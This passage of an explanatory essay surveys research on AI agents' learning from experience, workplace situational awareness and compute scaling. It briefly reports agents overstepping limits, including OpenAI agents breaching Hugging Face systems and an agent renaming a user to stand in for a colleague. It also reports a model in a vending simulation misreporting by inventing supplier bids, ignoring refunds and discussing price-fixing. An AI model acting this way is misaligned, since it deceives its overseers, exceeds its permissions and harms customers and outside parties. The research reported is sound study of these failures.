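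Another agent had stored the information it needed but didn't see that it applied. In the patient series, each study measures only some of the relevant variables, so the agent has to fill the gaps from earlier studies. At study 15, the data lacked the variables that defined 28 of the 36 groups of patients. The agent had seen those variables in earlier studies, but it decided that the groups came from "a different study schema" and gave all 28 the same survival rates. It scored 0.005, out of a possible average of 0.162.

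An agent sometimes does better without memory. Over 120 hands of poker, Sonnet 4.6 won 115 big blinds (the unit in which players count their winnings) with a notepad and 317 when it started each hand fresh. The opponents changed during the series, so notes about a player who calls every bet could lead it to lose chips against one who only continues with strong cards.

In *Reliable Knowledge Acquisition for Continual Learning Agents*, Huang and Ma (2026) measured how often stored lessons make later results worse. They removed, one at a time, the entries that four memory systems had saved during three of the series, and checked whether the results improved. The share of harmful entries was lowest for Mem0, at 12 to 13 per cent depending on the series, and highest for two systems that turn experience into general skills, at 26 to 33 per cent. One likely reason is that a general lesson applies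 to more situations, including some where it is wrong.

Huang and Ma's method treats facts and generalisations differently. An agent that sees an invoice covering two projects can record that fact at once. It accepts the rule that this supplier always bills two projects only after later invoices support it, and withdraws the rule if later invoices contradict it. Huang and Ma report that their method had the highest overall score with each of four models, ahead of both plain context and the other memory systems. They were testing their own method, but they also added the evidence check to two existing systems. The check raised one system's database score from 0.158 to 0.224, though both systems still scored below zero on the patient studies. Memory systems may therefore do worse than plain context partly because they rely on notes that lack enough evidence.

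### How much do the tasks have in common?

An agent can learn from earlier tasks only if they contain something useful for later ones. In *AGENTCL*, Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) therefore designed series of tasks so that later tasks could reuse solutions, evidence or working methods from earlier ones. They compared these with ordinary series that weren't designed for reuse. The tasks included programming, research and language questions, and the agents' weights stayed fixed.

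Memory designs differed clearly in how well they picked up new material on the linked series, but good and bad designs performed almost alike on the ordinary series. On ordinary series and on tasks held back for testing, the gains were often small, and memory sometimes made agents worse. *ContinualSkillBench*, which has five fields with 100 linked subtasks each, also finds that doing the tasks in sequence generally helps, though the amount varies widely by model and field.

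Continual Learning Bench and AGENTCL both use tasks chosen for what they share, which makes their scores harder to apply to a real job. Someone who processes invoices for the same suppliers every month may have even more to reuse from one task to the next, while a consultant who moves to a new industry each quarter has less. A 25 per cent gain on a series of linked tasks could mean almost no gain in the consultant's work.

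### The Continual Learning Exam

*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) comes closer to office work that people and AI do together. More than 50 professionals wrote 120 tasks covering 89 roles in fields such as finance, law and healthcare. Each task consists of five assignments in the same job, and the agent must pass one to reach the next. Later assignments may depend on files the agent produced earlier, a user's preferences, a rule of the profession or a method that worked before. The agents work with almost 24,000 files and 19 simulated applications, and an evaluation agent checks the results against criteria written by people. The models' weights are frozen, but the harness saves notes and other material between assignments.

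The best system, Claude Code with Opus 5, passed 47.7 per cent of the 600 assignments and completed all five assignments in a task 23.3 per cent of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex passed 33.2 per cent of the assignments. These scores look low partly because an agent that fails the second assignment in a task cannot attempt the remaining three.

They also can't show whether the agent learned. Suppose an agent has a 75 per cent chance of passing each assignment it reaches, and never gets better or worse. It would finish all five in 24 per cent of tasks (0.75^5 ≈ 0.24) and pass about 46 per cent of all assignments, which is very close to what Opus 5 achieved. Opus 5 may still have learned, because the later assignments may be harder, and an agent that kept a steady pass rate on harder work would have improved. Testing this would require a comparison with an agent that started at the third or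 fourth assignment without the earlier experience, which should be possible because the exam allows agents to start at later assignments.

Across 17 combinations of model and harness, exam scores rose by a median of 5.3 percentage points when agents received feedback after a failure and could revise their work once, compared with having a single attempt at each assignment. This doesn't show that agents retain what they learn, because feedback and a second try would help anyone, even if they later forgot the feedback. For a manager, the small improvement still suggests that one round of corrections often isn't enough to rescue a failed piece of work.

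### Faster work or better work?

In *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch*, Qin, Deng and colleagues (2026) compared two copies of an agent on research tasks, such as forecasting electricity demand or finding an equation that fits noisy data. One copy kept its session and files through a series of three to five related tasks, while the other started fresh each time. The agent had 30 minutes per task and could submit many solutions, but had to choose a final one before the time ran out.

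The researchers measured both the quality of the final solution and how early the agent found good ones. For the second measure, they averaged the score of the agent's best solution so far over the half-hour. If two agents both end with a solution worth 80 points, but one finds it after 3 minutes and the other after 12, their averages are 72 and 48.

| Model | Advantage over the half-hour (points) | Advantage in the final result (points) | Tasks where experience improved the final result (%) |
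|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | +21.3 | +0.4 | 62.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +20.9 | +7.6 | 66.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | +7.5 | −0.9 | 34.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +6.1 | −0.8 | 59.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | +3.0 | +0.2 | 51.9 |

All five agents found good solutions sooner with experience, but only Sonnet 4.6 ended up with clearly better ones. On average across the models, agents with experience scored 24 points higher than those without it after a quarter of the time, but only 1.2 points higher at the deadline. Most of the advantage came from reaching a first working solution earlier. Kimi K3 got there 9.2 minutes sooner with experience, perhaps because it could reuse code instead of writing it again.

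The two strongest models gained little or nothing in final quality from experience. Qin and colleagues suggest that such models already do well from a fresh start, leaving less room to improve. This is partly good news for employers, since a model that produces an excellent forecast on its first day may not need much practice. But these tasks contained everything the agent needed to find a good answer within half an hour. Working longer wouldn't help a fresh agent discover a fact that the task leaves out, such as that a charity audits every bill.

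The researchers also tried to separate the effect of useful lessons from the other benefits of an unbroken session. In one series, agents started every task fresh but received summary cards from earlier experiments, either in the same series or in an unrelated one. For Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, the unrelated cards improved the final result about as much as the relevant ones, compared with no cards. Very specific cards also led Sonnet to stay with a weaker type of forecasting model. These agents seem better at storing a lesson than at judging when to use it.

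These results come from a small experiment. The researchers ran most comparisons only once, so a difference of less than a point in the final result means very little. They repeated the GPT-5.6 Sol comparison three times, and the gain in its final result varied by at most 0.75 points.

### Practice at an unfamiliar game

Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* has an agent practise a fairly obscure card game about wilderness exploration, which models are unlikely to have memorised. One playthrough takes an experienced person two to four hours and offers up to 21 objectives. The agent plays ten times, and its score is the better of its last two attempts. Its context fills up several times during each playthrough, so it has to keep what it learns in summaries and notes.

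Epoch measures the effect of practice by comparing this score with the same model's score when it has only two playthroughs and must do its best immediately. In July 2026, the difference was roughly zero or negative for the models tested. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 completed five more objectives with ten playthroughs than with two in one setting, and other frontier models completed two or three more. This is strong evidence that models have recently become better at learning from notes, since their weights did not change during the ten games.

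The improvement may level off quickly, however. Epoch also tried giving models 18 playthroughs, but dropped this in September because the extra practice had little effect. People can need dozens of playthroughs to master the game. Opus 5.5 came out the same week, so the newest models might get more from a longer run.

Since the release of GPT-6 Astra, frontier models have scored above the median human player on average and occasionally matched the best. Astra's scores jumped when it found a way to exploit one card that lets a player avoid much of the planning around travel and fatigue. Earlier models had used the card without exploiting it in this way, but the best human player had found the same strategy. Epoch then banned the card to test broader learning, and its published score for Astra comes from games without the card. A high final score doesn't show that Astra improved with experience,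 because it may have played well from the beginning. Epoch no longer publishes learning scores for each model.

An agent's settings can affect its score as much as practice does. Claude Fable 5 scored 11.9 percentage points lower when the harness compacted its context at 250,000 tokens instead of near the limit of its window. That drop equals about two and a half objectives, as much as most frontier models gained from practice. GPT-5.5 scored 13.3 points higher with the earlier compaction.

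Generality Labs, which audits benchmarks, found that agents filled their notes with irrelevant anecdotes and left contradictions unresolved. It thought Epoch's setup held the models back and suggested making them reorganise their notes regularly. Epoch accepts that models could probably learn more with better support, but it wants to know whether they keep good notes without being told to. An employer might care about both abilities, since it would want the best harness available but wouldn't want to tidy the agent's notes every week.

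### ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 tests learning over a shorter period. The agent enters a small, unfamiliar game without instructions and has to find out by trial and error what its actions do and what counts as winning. It can use what it learns on one level to help with the next. People can solve all the games.

According to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, the best score when it launched in March 2026 was 0.50 per cent, from Claude Opus 4.6. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2 per cent in July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent in September. Each score is for a different frontier model in its first months, so the rise shows how much better newer models are at this kind of learning, not that any one model improved over the six months. Some of the rise could also come from training on similar games, which would make the test more familiar.

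Even so, after September it is hard to say that AI systems can't learn from their own experience at all, because Astra often managed to work out rules that nobody had told it. But feedback in an office is rarely as quick as in a game, and workers can rarely start again.

On the same day, Astra scored 99.9 per cent with a harness that used context-management features designed by OpenAI. The ARC Prize Foundation uses the 62.7 per cent from its standard harness to compare models, because that harness treats every provider alike. The weights were the same in both tests, so the extra 37 points came from the software around the model. This suggests that on the standard harness Astra often lost or mishandled information it was able to use. A customer can choose the better harness, so the higher score is more relevant to what Astra can do in practice, at least in games of this length.

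*Tracing the Thoughts of a Coding Agent Playing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) looks more closely at what an agent carries from one level to the next. The agent kept all its knowledge in a folder of files, and the researchers examined 4,786 scripts it wrote across 689 level transitions. It usually kept the rule it had learned but discarded the script that had established it. When it rewrote the rule, it separated what was always true of the game from what had been true only of the last level. Old files could still mislead the agent, as old notes misled the poker player.

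### What nobody has measured

A gain of 25 per cent is hard to judge without knowing how much a person would gain on the same series. A good analyst might capture 40 or 90 per cent of the available improvement on the database questions. Snorkel AI is collecting human results for some of the series in Continual Learning Bench, but had not published any by late November 2026.

Epoch has results from 13 people who played its game under conditions close to the agents', but it measures their learning differently. A person can't forget the game and start again with only two attempts, so Epoch compares each player's last two playthroughs with the first two. The players knew that their first attempts wouldn't count, which may make their improvement look larger, although Epoch saw no sign that they weren't trying. Some had also played this game or similar ones before. The results are useful for comparing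 final scores, but not for measuring exactly how much faster people learn than agents.

The tests are also short compared with a job. An agent that handles 40 invoices a day will handle 5,000 in 125 working days, or about six months. The longest series in Continual Learning Bench has 120 hands of poker. *MetaClaw* (2026) includes a test with 934 questions spread over 44 simulated working days, in which workplace rules change as users give feedback. *SCLATE* (2026) provides a simulated clock for runs that represent days or weeks, and lets researchers test a model, its harness and its memory together. Both cover much less time than Patel's six months with a video editor. Notes that work well for 44 days could become contradictory or too long to search reliably after a year.

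None of the agents in the main tests here learned by changing its weights. Asawa and colleagues left such methods out of their first round and hope that other researchers will add them. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* points out that the field now largely treats continual learning as a problem of managing context. Self-distillation and designs such as Hope have done well on their own tests, but mostly with much smaller models and different tasks. A fair comparison would have a capable model process the same months of invoices twice, once with notes and once with regular training, and give both versions the same corrections.

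## How well do AI agents understand the situation they work in?

An agent that has stored a company's rules still has to notice when one applies, and the agent in the patient studies of Continual Learning Bench failed to do this. People at work have to connect what they know to the situation in front of them all day, often when it involves things nobody has asked them to look at.

Colwell's *An Agent Walks Into a Bar* describes a case in which a company's AI agent approves the whole bill for a six-person team dinner under the global meal policy. But the finance department had changed the rules for that region 11 weeks earlier, in a system the agent never checked. Two of the diners were contingent (temporary) workers, who have a lower meal limit than permanent staff. A director also has to sign off anything over 500 dollars before the company pays it. Suppose the dinner cost 90 dollars a head,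 or 540 dollars in total, and the regional limits are 100 dollars for permanent staff and 60 dollars for contingent workers. The company should then pay 480 dollars.

The agent can go wrong here at each of Mica Endsley's three levels of situational awareness (the workplace kind, not a model's knowledge that it is an AI being tested). If it never opens the regional policy, it has failed at perception. If it reads the guest list but treats all six people as staff, it has failed at comprehension, because it has seen the names without understanding what they mean for the bill. It could get the limits right but fail at projection, by paying 480 dollars without foreseeing a dispute. The two contingent workers came because their manager invited them, and they will each be 30 dollars out of pocket. A good assistant would write to the manager before paying.

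### Why did the agent get it wrong?

The agent may have wrongly approved the bill because the company never wrote the information down, because the company kept it where the agent couldn't reach it, or because the agent had it but didn't see that it mattered. Each cause needs a different remedy, but the mistake looks the same in all three cases.

| What went wrong | In the expenses example | What more training could do | What the firm could do |
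|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody wrote it down | Does a 540-dollar claim that the agent cuts to 480 still need the director? | Teach the agent to ask | Decide, and tell the agent |
| The agent had no access | The regional policy is in a closed system | Teach the agent to suspect that a document is missing | Open the system or send the file |
| The agent overlooked it | The guest list marks two people as contingent | Teach the agent to check who people are before applying a limit | Add a checklist or an automatic check |

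More training would help most with what the agent overlooks. A developer could have a model practise on thousands of claims in which a detail in one document changes how another applies. But training can't teach the agent an unwritten rule that only the finance director knows, or give it access to a system the company has closed to it. In those cases, training can at most teach the agent to act like a sensible new employee, who suspects there is a regional policy and asks for it.

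A firm could find out which problem it has by rerunning the tasks its agent failed. Suppose the agent gets 100 claims wrong. The firm gives it every relevant document, and it now gets 45 of them right, so in those cases it had lacked documents it needed. A manager then points to the passage that matters in each remaining claim. This fixes another 30, where the agent had overlooked the passage. Explaining the firm's unwritten rules fixes 20 more. The last five may be arithmetic errors.

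Giving an agent access to every system can also hurt its performance. Colwell cites research in which every major model performed worse as its input got longer, even when the task was no harder. An agent given the regional policy along with 400 other files may overlook the policy.

Colwell concludes that the agent needs clean, current information more than it needs intelligence. She works for Workday, which sells software for managing staff and finances, so she has a commercial interest in saying so. Her example also gives some support to the opposite conclusion. Most firms' files are messy, and competent new employees cope by asking which policy applies. An agent that approves the bill without asking has poor judgement as well as poor information.

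### An agent on more than 20 teams

*Working with Agentic 'Teammates'* (Qadri, Denton and colleagues, 2026) studies an agent that a large technology company put into the group chats, shared folders and bug trackers of more than 20 of its teams. The agent wrote over 11,000 responses in five months. It could act without being asked, for example by filing bugs or scheduling meetings. The researchers interviewed 17 people from 11 of the teams. Some of the researchers had built the agent, but they took no part in the interviews.

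The agent treated every file in a shared folder as current and authoritative. It quoted old, speculative notes in discussions as if they were settled, and it mistook differences between versions of a document for contradictions. One morning, developers arrived to find a string of notifications about supposed errors it had flagged overnight. None of the files was marked as out of date, but people can usually tell from a file's age, its author and what has happened since, and the agent probably had much of that evidence too.

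It also tagged one team's vice-president in 16 engineering bugs. The company may have no written rule against asking a vice-president to look at a routine bug, but hardly any company needs one, because people bring that knowledge with them from other offices. A model could learn an unwritten rule like this in training because it is common to most workplaces, but probably not the invoice rule about the charity, which exists in only one office.

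In another case, someone in the chat asked a colleague how their poster was coming along. The colleague replied that it was looking good and that they couldn't wait to show everyone. The agent, which had access to the file, then posted a link to the unfinished poster. It failed to understand that the reply implied the colleague wasn't ready to share it.

Some failures came from the developers' reasonable decision to protect people's privacy by keeping the agent's private conversations out of its memory for group chats. A few users then complained that the agent couldn't hear something in confidence and act on it discreetly, as a good programme manager does. A software setting won't solve this for the agent, because even the engineers couldn't always tell which information they should share widely, according to one participant.

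The agent also had successes. It politely moved two people who were dominating a 1,500-person channel into a side thread, and one user called it a lifesaver. Because the researchers chose people with a range of opinions and did not count failures, the study shows what kinds of mistakes such an agent makes but not how often.

### When the agent could have found out

A test that puts everything the agent needs within reach can separate overlooking from the other two causes. *Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) tests agents in 205 simulated situations built around actions on an iPhone. Each starts with a simple request and has requirements the user doesn't mention but the agent can discover by looking around.

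In one task, the user wants to connect a colleague's AirPods so that they can each wear one earbud and listen to a podcast together. Connecting them is easy, but the agent should also switch the sound to mono, or each person will hear only one of the two stereo channels. It should also centre the balance, which is set far to one side, and restart the podcast, because switching to mono pauses it. An agent passes only if it does all of this.

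The best of 16 models, GPT-5.2-pro, passed 48.3 per cent of the situations, though it met 72.7 per cent of the separate requirements on average. In 156 partly successful attempts where the agent could have found the missing information, the researchers saw the same few mistakes. Agents acted before examining the situation, turned on a feature without the settings it depended on, or changed something without checking whether the change should be temporary.

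These scores don't mean that an agent would mishandle half the requests in an office, because the researchers kept only situations that at least one leading model failed and at least one passed, and the agents couldn't ask the user anything. All the models date from before 2026, and the paper gives no results for the Fable or GPT-6 families. But missing notes and closed systems can't explain the failures, so this is some of the clearest evidence that models overlook things they could have noticed.

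Newer models did not always do better. GPT-5 passed 44.9 per cent, GPT-5.1 passed 20.5 per cent, and GPT-5.2 passed 33.7 per cent. Letting models reason for longer added about 1.5 percentage points for GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 and nothing for the others.

### Running a shop

For *Project Vend* (2025), Anthropic and the testing firm Andon Labs had Claude run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, with a fridge, some baskets and a tablet for payment. The agent, named Claudius, chose the stock, set prices, ordered from wholesalers and dealt with customers over the office chat. It kept notes because the shop's full history would not fit in its context window.

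The first Claudius, based on Claude Sonnet 3.7, lost money. When a customer offered it $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, it said only that it would keep the request in mind. It sold Coke Zero for $3 next to a staff fridge where the same drink was free, and kept doing so after a customer pointed this out. It offered a 25 per cent discount to Anthropic employees, who made up about 99 per cent of its customers. When one of them questioned the discount, Claudius agreed and announced that it would end discount codes, but brought them back within days.

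Claudius had the relevant facts in each of these cases, at least after someone told it. The discount was also partly a failure of memory, since the agent had understood the problem at the time. Its losses on metal cubes came instead from quoting prices before finding out what the cubes would cost.

For the second phase, Anthropic used Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5. Claudius could always see what it had paid for its stock, compare suppliers in a web browser and look up its past dealings with customers. Anthropic also made it check prices and delivery times before answering a request. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared, and the shop expanded to New York and London. Anthropic counts the compulsory procedures among the most effective changes and compares them to institutional memory. Because Anthropic changed the model, tools and instructions together, it is unclear how much of the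 improvement came from a better understanding of the business.

Adding a second agent as chief executive helped much less. Discounts fell by about 80 per cent, but the executive approved requests for lenient treatment eight times as often as it refused them, and it tripled the number of refunds. It used the same underlying model as Claudius and had many of the same blind spots. It also welcomed a proposal to fix the price of a large quantity of onions months in advance, until an employee explained that a 1958 American law bans that kind of contract. The agents could have looked up the law, but nothing about the request prompted them to check.

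Hostile customers were even harder for the agent to handle. Anthropic let reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* run a version of the shop in their newsroom. According to Futurism, the shop started with $1,000 and went broke after ordering a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish.

Andon Labs also has a simulated version, in which it can give every model the same year of business. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes the current test, in which each model runs a vending machine for a simulated year and deals with dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and demands for refunds. Each model's score is the average amount of money it has at the end of five runs. A run starts with 500 dollars and uses between 60 and 100 million tokens, according to the Japanese site TechFeed, which also reports the best result found for a 2026 model, an average of 11,182 dollars for Claude Opus 5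 in July. That is about 18 per cent of the 63,000 dollars or so that Andon Labs estimates a good human strategy would make, although no person has played the year to check the estimate.

Models have clearly improved at understanding their situation. Epoch AI notes that in the original Vending-Bench, they sometimes "derailed" and lost large sums well before their context windows were full. But a higher balance doesn't always mean that a model understands its situation better. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 invented supplier bids and ignored complaints that should have led to refunds. In a separate contest against two other models, Opus 5 came second with about $7,000, behind GPT-5.6 Sol with about $7,400, and the agents also discussed fixing prices. A real shop that behaved like this might soon lose its customers or end up in court,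 and the simulation may not penalize such behavior enough. Andon Labs' *Learnings from testing Claude Opus 4.8* (2026) also suggests this, since that model behaved better than its predecessor but earned much less.

*Mapping the limitations of current AI systems*, a review by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), cites the first shop's failure to make a profit as evidence that AI struggles in complex environments, but later results have made that example out of date. The review's interviews are more useful. Most of the experts interviewed expect that scaling up language models will be enough to automate most mental work, yet the review lists eight limitations to overcome first, including coping with messy, changing workplaces and learning on the job.

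### Simulated colleagues and untidy tasks

Most office workers depend on colleagues. *TheAgentCompany* (Xu, Song et al., 2024) simulates a small software firm with its own code repository, shared documents, project tracker and chat system. Language models play the agent's colleagues. The 175 tasks cover areas such as programming, finance and personnel, and some require asking the right colleague a question.

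Each task is worth a number of points, and the benchmark reports both the share of tasks that an agent finishes and a score that includes part marks:

score = 0.5 × (points earned / points available) + 0.5 × (1 if the task is complete, otherwise 0)

The best agent, running on Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed 30.3 per cent of tasks and scored 39.3 per cent on average. These two figures imply that it earned about 48 per cent of the available points overall, and about a quarter of the points on the tasks it failed.

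Agents did worse on administrative and financial work than on programming, though most people would find the programming harder. They also did badly on tasks that used the chat system. In one, the agent asked a colleague named Alex whom it should introduce itself to next. Alex suggested Chen Xinyi, who worked on the website. The agent didn't understand that it should now contact her, and marked the task as finished.

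Gemini 2.5 Pro is an old model, and the paper has no results from 2026. Newer models score far higher on the Remote Labor Index, so a current one would probably do much better in this simulated company too. It might still do less well with real colleagues. Simulated ones answer promptly and have nothing else to do, and researchers don't yet know how well they represent real ones.

METR, an organisation that measures how well AI agents work on their own, checked software and research tasks for 16 kinds of "messiness" in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). These included whether the task is new, whether the agent has limited resources, and whether the surroundings change while it works. Agents did worse on messier tasks than expected from how long the tasks take people. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* points out that no model succeeded more than 30 per cent of the time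 on the messier half.

These models date from early 2025 or earlier. METR's time horizon at 50 per cent success has since risen from about 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, but that figure doesn't separate messy tasks from tidy ones. In the original data, models improved on both at similar rates, which is a reason to think that messiness delays automation without blocking it. Messiness also includes difficulties other than understanding the situation. For example, a task that allows only one attempt is harder even for an agent that fully understands its situation, because it cannot try again.

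METR (2025) later compared automatic tests with human judgement. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet tried to resolve real issues in software projects, its code passed the maintainers' tests 38 per cent of the time. METR then reviewed some of the submissions by hand and found that none was good enough to accept as it stood. The code often did its main job but didn't meet the project's other expectations, some of which are in written guidelines and some of which a newcomer can only infer from the existing code. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra still had the same problem when Epoch AI tried them on its own work.

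### Knowing the limits of one's authority

Part of understanding a situation is knowing what you have the right to do. An agent could work out the dinner bill perfectly and still have no right to pay it. *Harder Than the Task* (Barres, Barton and colleagues, 2026) borrows a distinction from organisation theory between formal authority, which is the right to decide, and real authority, which is effective control and depends partly on who knows most. An agent that has read every policy may know more about the dinner than the director does, but the director still has to sign for the payment.

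Claudius made a small mistake of this kind when an employee reported thefts from the shop. It tried to hire that employee as a security officer for ten dollars an hour, which is below California's minimum wage. When a colleague pointed out that it had no authority to hire anyone, it replied that its chief executive would have to approve. It seems to have known the rule, or at least stated it immediately when challenged, but it hadn't applied the rule before making the offer.

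Authority in an office is often less clear than this. A member of one of the teams that Qadri and colleagues studied compared their agent to an intern with nine people telling it what to do. If the manager asks the agent to pay for the dinner today and finance asks it to wait, the agent has to know whose request to follow, which may depend on the amount. An agent may also be able to do something it doesn't have permission to do, as with the unfinished poster.

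Sometimes an agent goes past a limit that it seems to understand. In TheAgentCompany, one agent evidently knew which colleague it was supposed to ask but couldn't find them, so it renamed another user to match. In a far more serious case in July 2026, OpenAI agents went outside their assigned scope during an evaluation and breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Such incidents alone don't show whether the agents misunderstood their limits or disregarded them.

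To tell whether an agent misunderstood its limits or ignored them, one would need to know what it took them to be before it acted. If an expenses agent says that it may approve 540 dollars alone, it has misunderstood, and a clearer rule or better training in reading rules should help. If it correctly says that the director must sign and then pays anyway, more information about the company won't help. Barres and colleagues likewise separate an agent's ability to find its way around an organisation from its conduct there. A model could get better at finding its way around while its conduct stayed the same or got worse.

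A firm can protect itself without knowing whether an agent is confused or wilful. It can set up the payment system to refuse anything over 500 dollars without the director's approval. Anthropic never gave Claudius a way to make purchases directly, so it always had to go through a person. But someone has to think of each limit in advance, and nobody at Anthropic had thought to forbid onion contracts.

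### A separate ability, or several familiar ones?

Patel lists situational awareness alongside learning on the job as something workers need, which suggests that it is a separate ability. The best argument for this is that an easy task can have a difficult setting, and a difficult task an easy one. Barres and colleagues give the example of working out employees' service start dates after two companies merge. The calculation is trivial, but the facts are spread across a handbook, the merger agreement, an outside consultant, a benefits administrator and former employees. Some of these sources contradict each other, and some are confidential. An agent that can solve hard engineering problems from a complete specification might do this task badly.

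Test results give the argument some support. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 did worse than the earlier GPT-5 on unstated requirements, which would be surprising if models got better at noticing such requirements simply through general progress. Barres and colleagues also cite research finding that social skills predict the performance of human groups about as well as measured intelligence does. They caution, however, that social skill is not the same as the ability they have in mind.

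The opposing view is that situational awareness is no more than having the right information, remembering it and using good judgement. It is hard to say what else the expenses agent would need. The second Claudius became a better shopkeeper with newer models, a view of its own costs and a rule to check before answering. The habits that Sirdeshmukh and Wetter found, such as acting before looking around, look like ordinary carelessness, which also spoils work that involves no colleagues. One of their results also supports this view. GPT-5.2-pro passed 14.6 percentage points more of the situations than plain GPT-5.2, so whatever makes it the stronger model helped here too.

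The second view fits the failures better because they are so varied. Not seeing a shop's costs, mistaking an old file for a current one and exposing a private poster don't seem to have the same cause. But "judgement" then covers a lot, including seeing which of 400 files matters to a dinner bill. That is a large part of what people mean by understanding a situation, and agents still fail at it when they can open every file. One breakthrough probably won't supply situational awareness, since better models will keep improving this judgement and companies will still have to write down their rules and open their systems.

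Researchers could test the two views against each other by giving several models the same technical task in a simple setting and a complicated one, with good notes and full access in both. If there is a separate ability, some models should do consistently better in the complicated settings than their results in the simple ones predict, across different kinds of work. Barres and colleagues propose varying the setting in this way. A customer-service benchmark, τ²-bench, already does this on a small scale, and agents succeed substantially less often when they have to guide a user through a task than when they do it alone. This shows that guiding people is harder, but not yet that it depends on a separate ability.

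No accepted benchmark measures situational awareness at work as a whole. Barres and colleagues had a language model go through the papers behind 522 prominent benchmarks and look for six features of work in organisations, including dependence on other people's tasks, scattered information, divided authority and changing conditions. According to their papers, only 23 per cent of the benchmarks include any of the six, and 16 per cent measure performance on one separately. The review found none in GDPval or the Remote Labor Index. It could have missed features that a benchmark has but its paper doesn't mention. The features are becoming more common, and a third of the benchmarks published in 2026 include at least one. But most benchmarks that include a feature cover only a narrow part of it. All 27 that involve authority deal with formal authority, often as a written policy that the agent only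 has to follow. The agent needs something that a colleague knows in only four of the 522.

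## Does past AI progress suggest that new abilities need far more compute?

A developer whose model lacks judgement, or learns too little from experience, could train a much bigger one. In an April 2025 interview with Patel, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil, the founders of Mechanize, used the history of AI to estimate how much bigger it might have to be.

They start with AlexNet, a 2012 network that recognised objects in photographs. Between AlexNet and the largest models of early 2025, training compute grew by nine or ten orders of magnitude (factors of ten). Besiroglu counts roughly three large abilities that AI gained over that time: playing complex games such as Go and Dota, then using language well, and then reasoning abstractly, which includes programming and mathematics. Each ability therefore took about three orders of magnitude, or a thousandfold increase in compute.

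Besiroglu then suggests that, to match people at remote work, AI may still need to stay coherent over very long tasks, act as a competent agent, and understand images and sound as fully as a person does. If each ability takes three orders of magnitude more compute, as in the past, all three would take nine. But he thinks compute can grow by only three or four orders of magnitude before the world is spending a sizeable share of its output on data centres, power and chip factories. That would be enough for one ability and perhaps a little of the next.

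Besiroglu said "maybe" before nearly every step, and he was sketching an argument, not reporting a measurement. Working through the numbers still shows which steps matter.

### What an ability costs in years

According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), training compute for the largest language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, three orders of magnitude take:

3 / log₁₀(5) ≈ 4.3 years

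Three abilities would take about 13 years, or until 2038, if compute could keep growing that fast.

Developers also get more out of the same compute each year through better algorithms and data. Effective compute is the amount of physical compute multiplied by this efficiency gain. If physical compute grows fivefold every year and efficiency triples, effective compute grows fifteenfold a year, and three orders of magnitude take only 3 / log₁₀(15) ≈ 2.6 years.

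This calculation makes progress look faster than it should, because it measures future growth in effective compute but the requirements of past abilities in ordinary compute. Algorithms were improving before 2025 too. If they improved threefold a year for the twelve and a half years after AlexNet, they added about six orders of magnitude to the nine from compute. The three abilities then required fifteen orders of magnitude in total, or five each. If effective compute grows fifteenfold a year, five orders of magnitude take 5 / log₁₀(15) years, which is about 4.3 again.

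A different estimate of algorithmic progress barely changes the time until the next ability. If algorithms improve tenfold a year, each past ability took about seven orders of magnitude of effective compute, and the next one still takes a little over four years. If compute and algorithmic efficiency both keep growing at steady rates, this calculation has new abilities arriving at the same pace as before. Algorithmic progress can bring the next ability sooner only if it speeds up.

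### How fast do algorithms improve?

Several estimates put algorithmic progress at close to threefold a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell by a factor of five to ten each year. It attributed about threefold a year to algorithms, after restricting the data to open models to remove the effects of competition and adjusting for cheaper hardware. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) compares this with an Epoch AI estimate that works out to 2.8-fold and Dario Amodei's guess of about fourfold.

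Other estimates are much further apart. Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, finds a gain of only 1.6-fold a year when the data and model size stay the same. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gets its much higher figure by looking at how little compute later models need to match a level that earlier models reached. Anson Ho, in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, gives a best guess of tenfold, with an 80 per cent chance that it is between twofold and fiftyfold. He thinks much of the gain comes from better training data, which Gundlach's figure leaves out.

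Besiroglu's argument depends more on whether algorithms would keep improving if compute grew more slowly. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to account for an estimated 22,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. They removed important innovations from small models one at a time to see how much each had helped. Even with an allowance for untested innovations, they could explain less than a hundredfold gain at that scale. Much of the rest came from innovations that help more as models get larger. Ho cites their finding that the Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design, the LSTM, in training runs of 10¹⁵ FLOP, but 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP.

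Erdil (2025) had similarly argued in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* that most important innovations seem to work only with a lot of compute. If so, a slowdown in compute growth would also slow algorithmic progress. But the experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ FLOP, and the researchers had to extrapolate across five orders of magnitude to reach the size of real models. Ho also notes that models improved in the year before his February 2026 article without much growth in training compute, and he thinks better data is probably the reason.

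### How long can compute keep growing?

Training compute grows partly because chips improve, but mostly because companies spend more. According to Epoch AI's figures, the cost of training rises 3.5-fold a year and the chip performance each dollar buys rises 1.49-fold a year, which together give 5.2-fold annual growth in compute.

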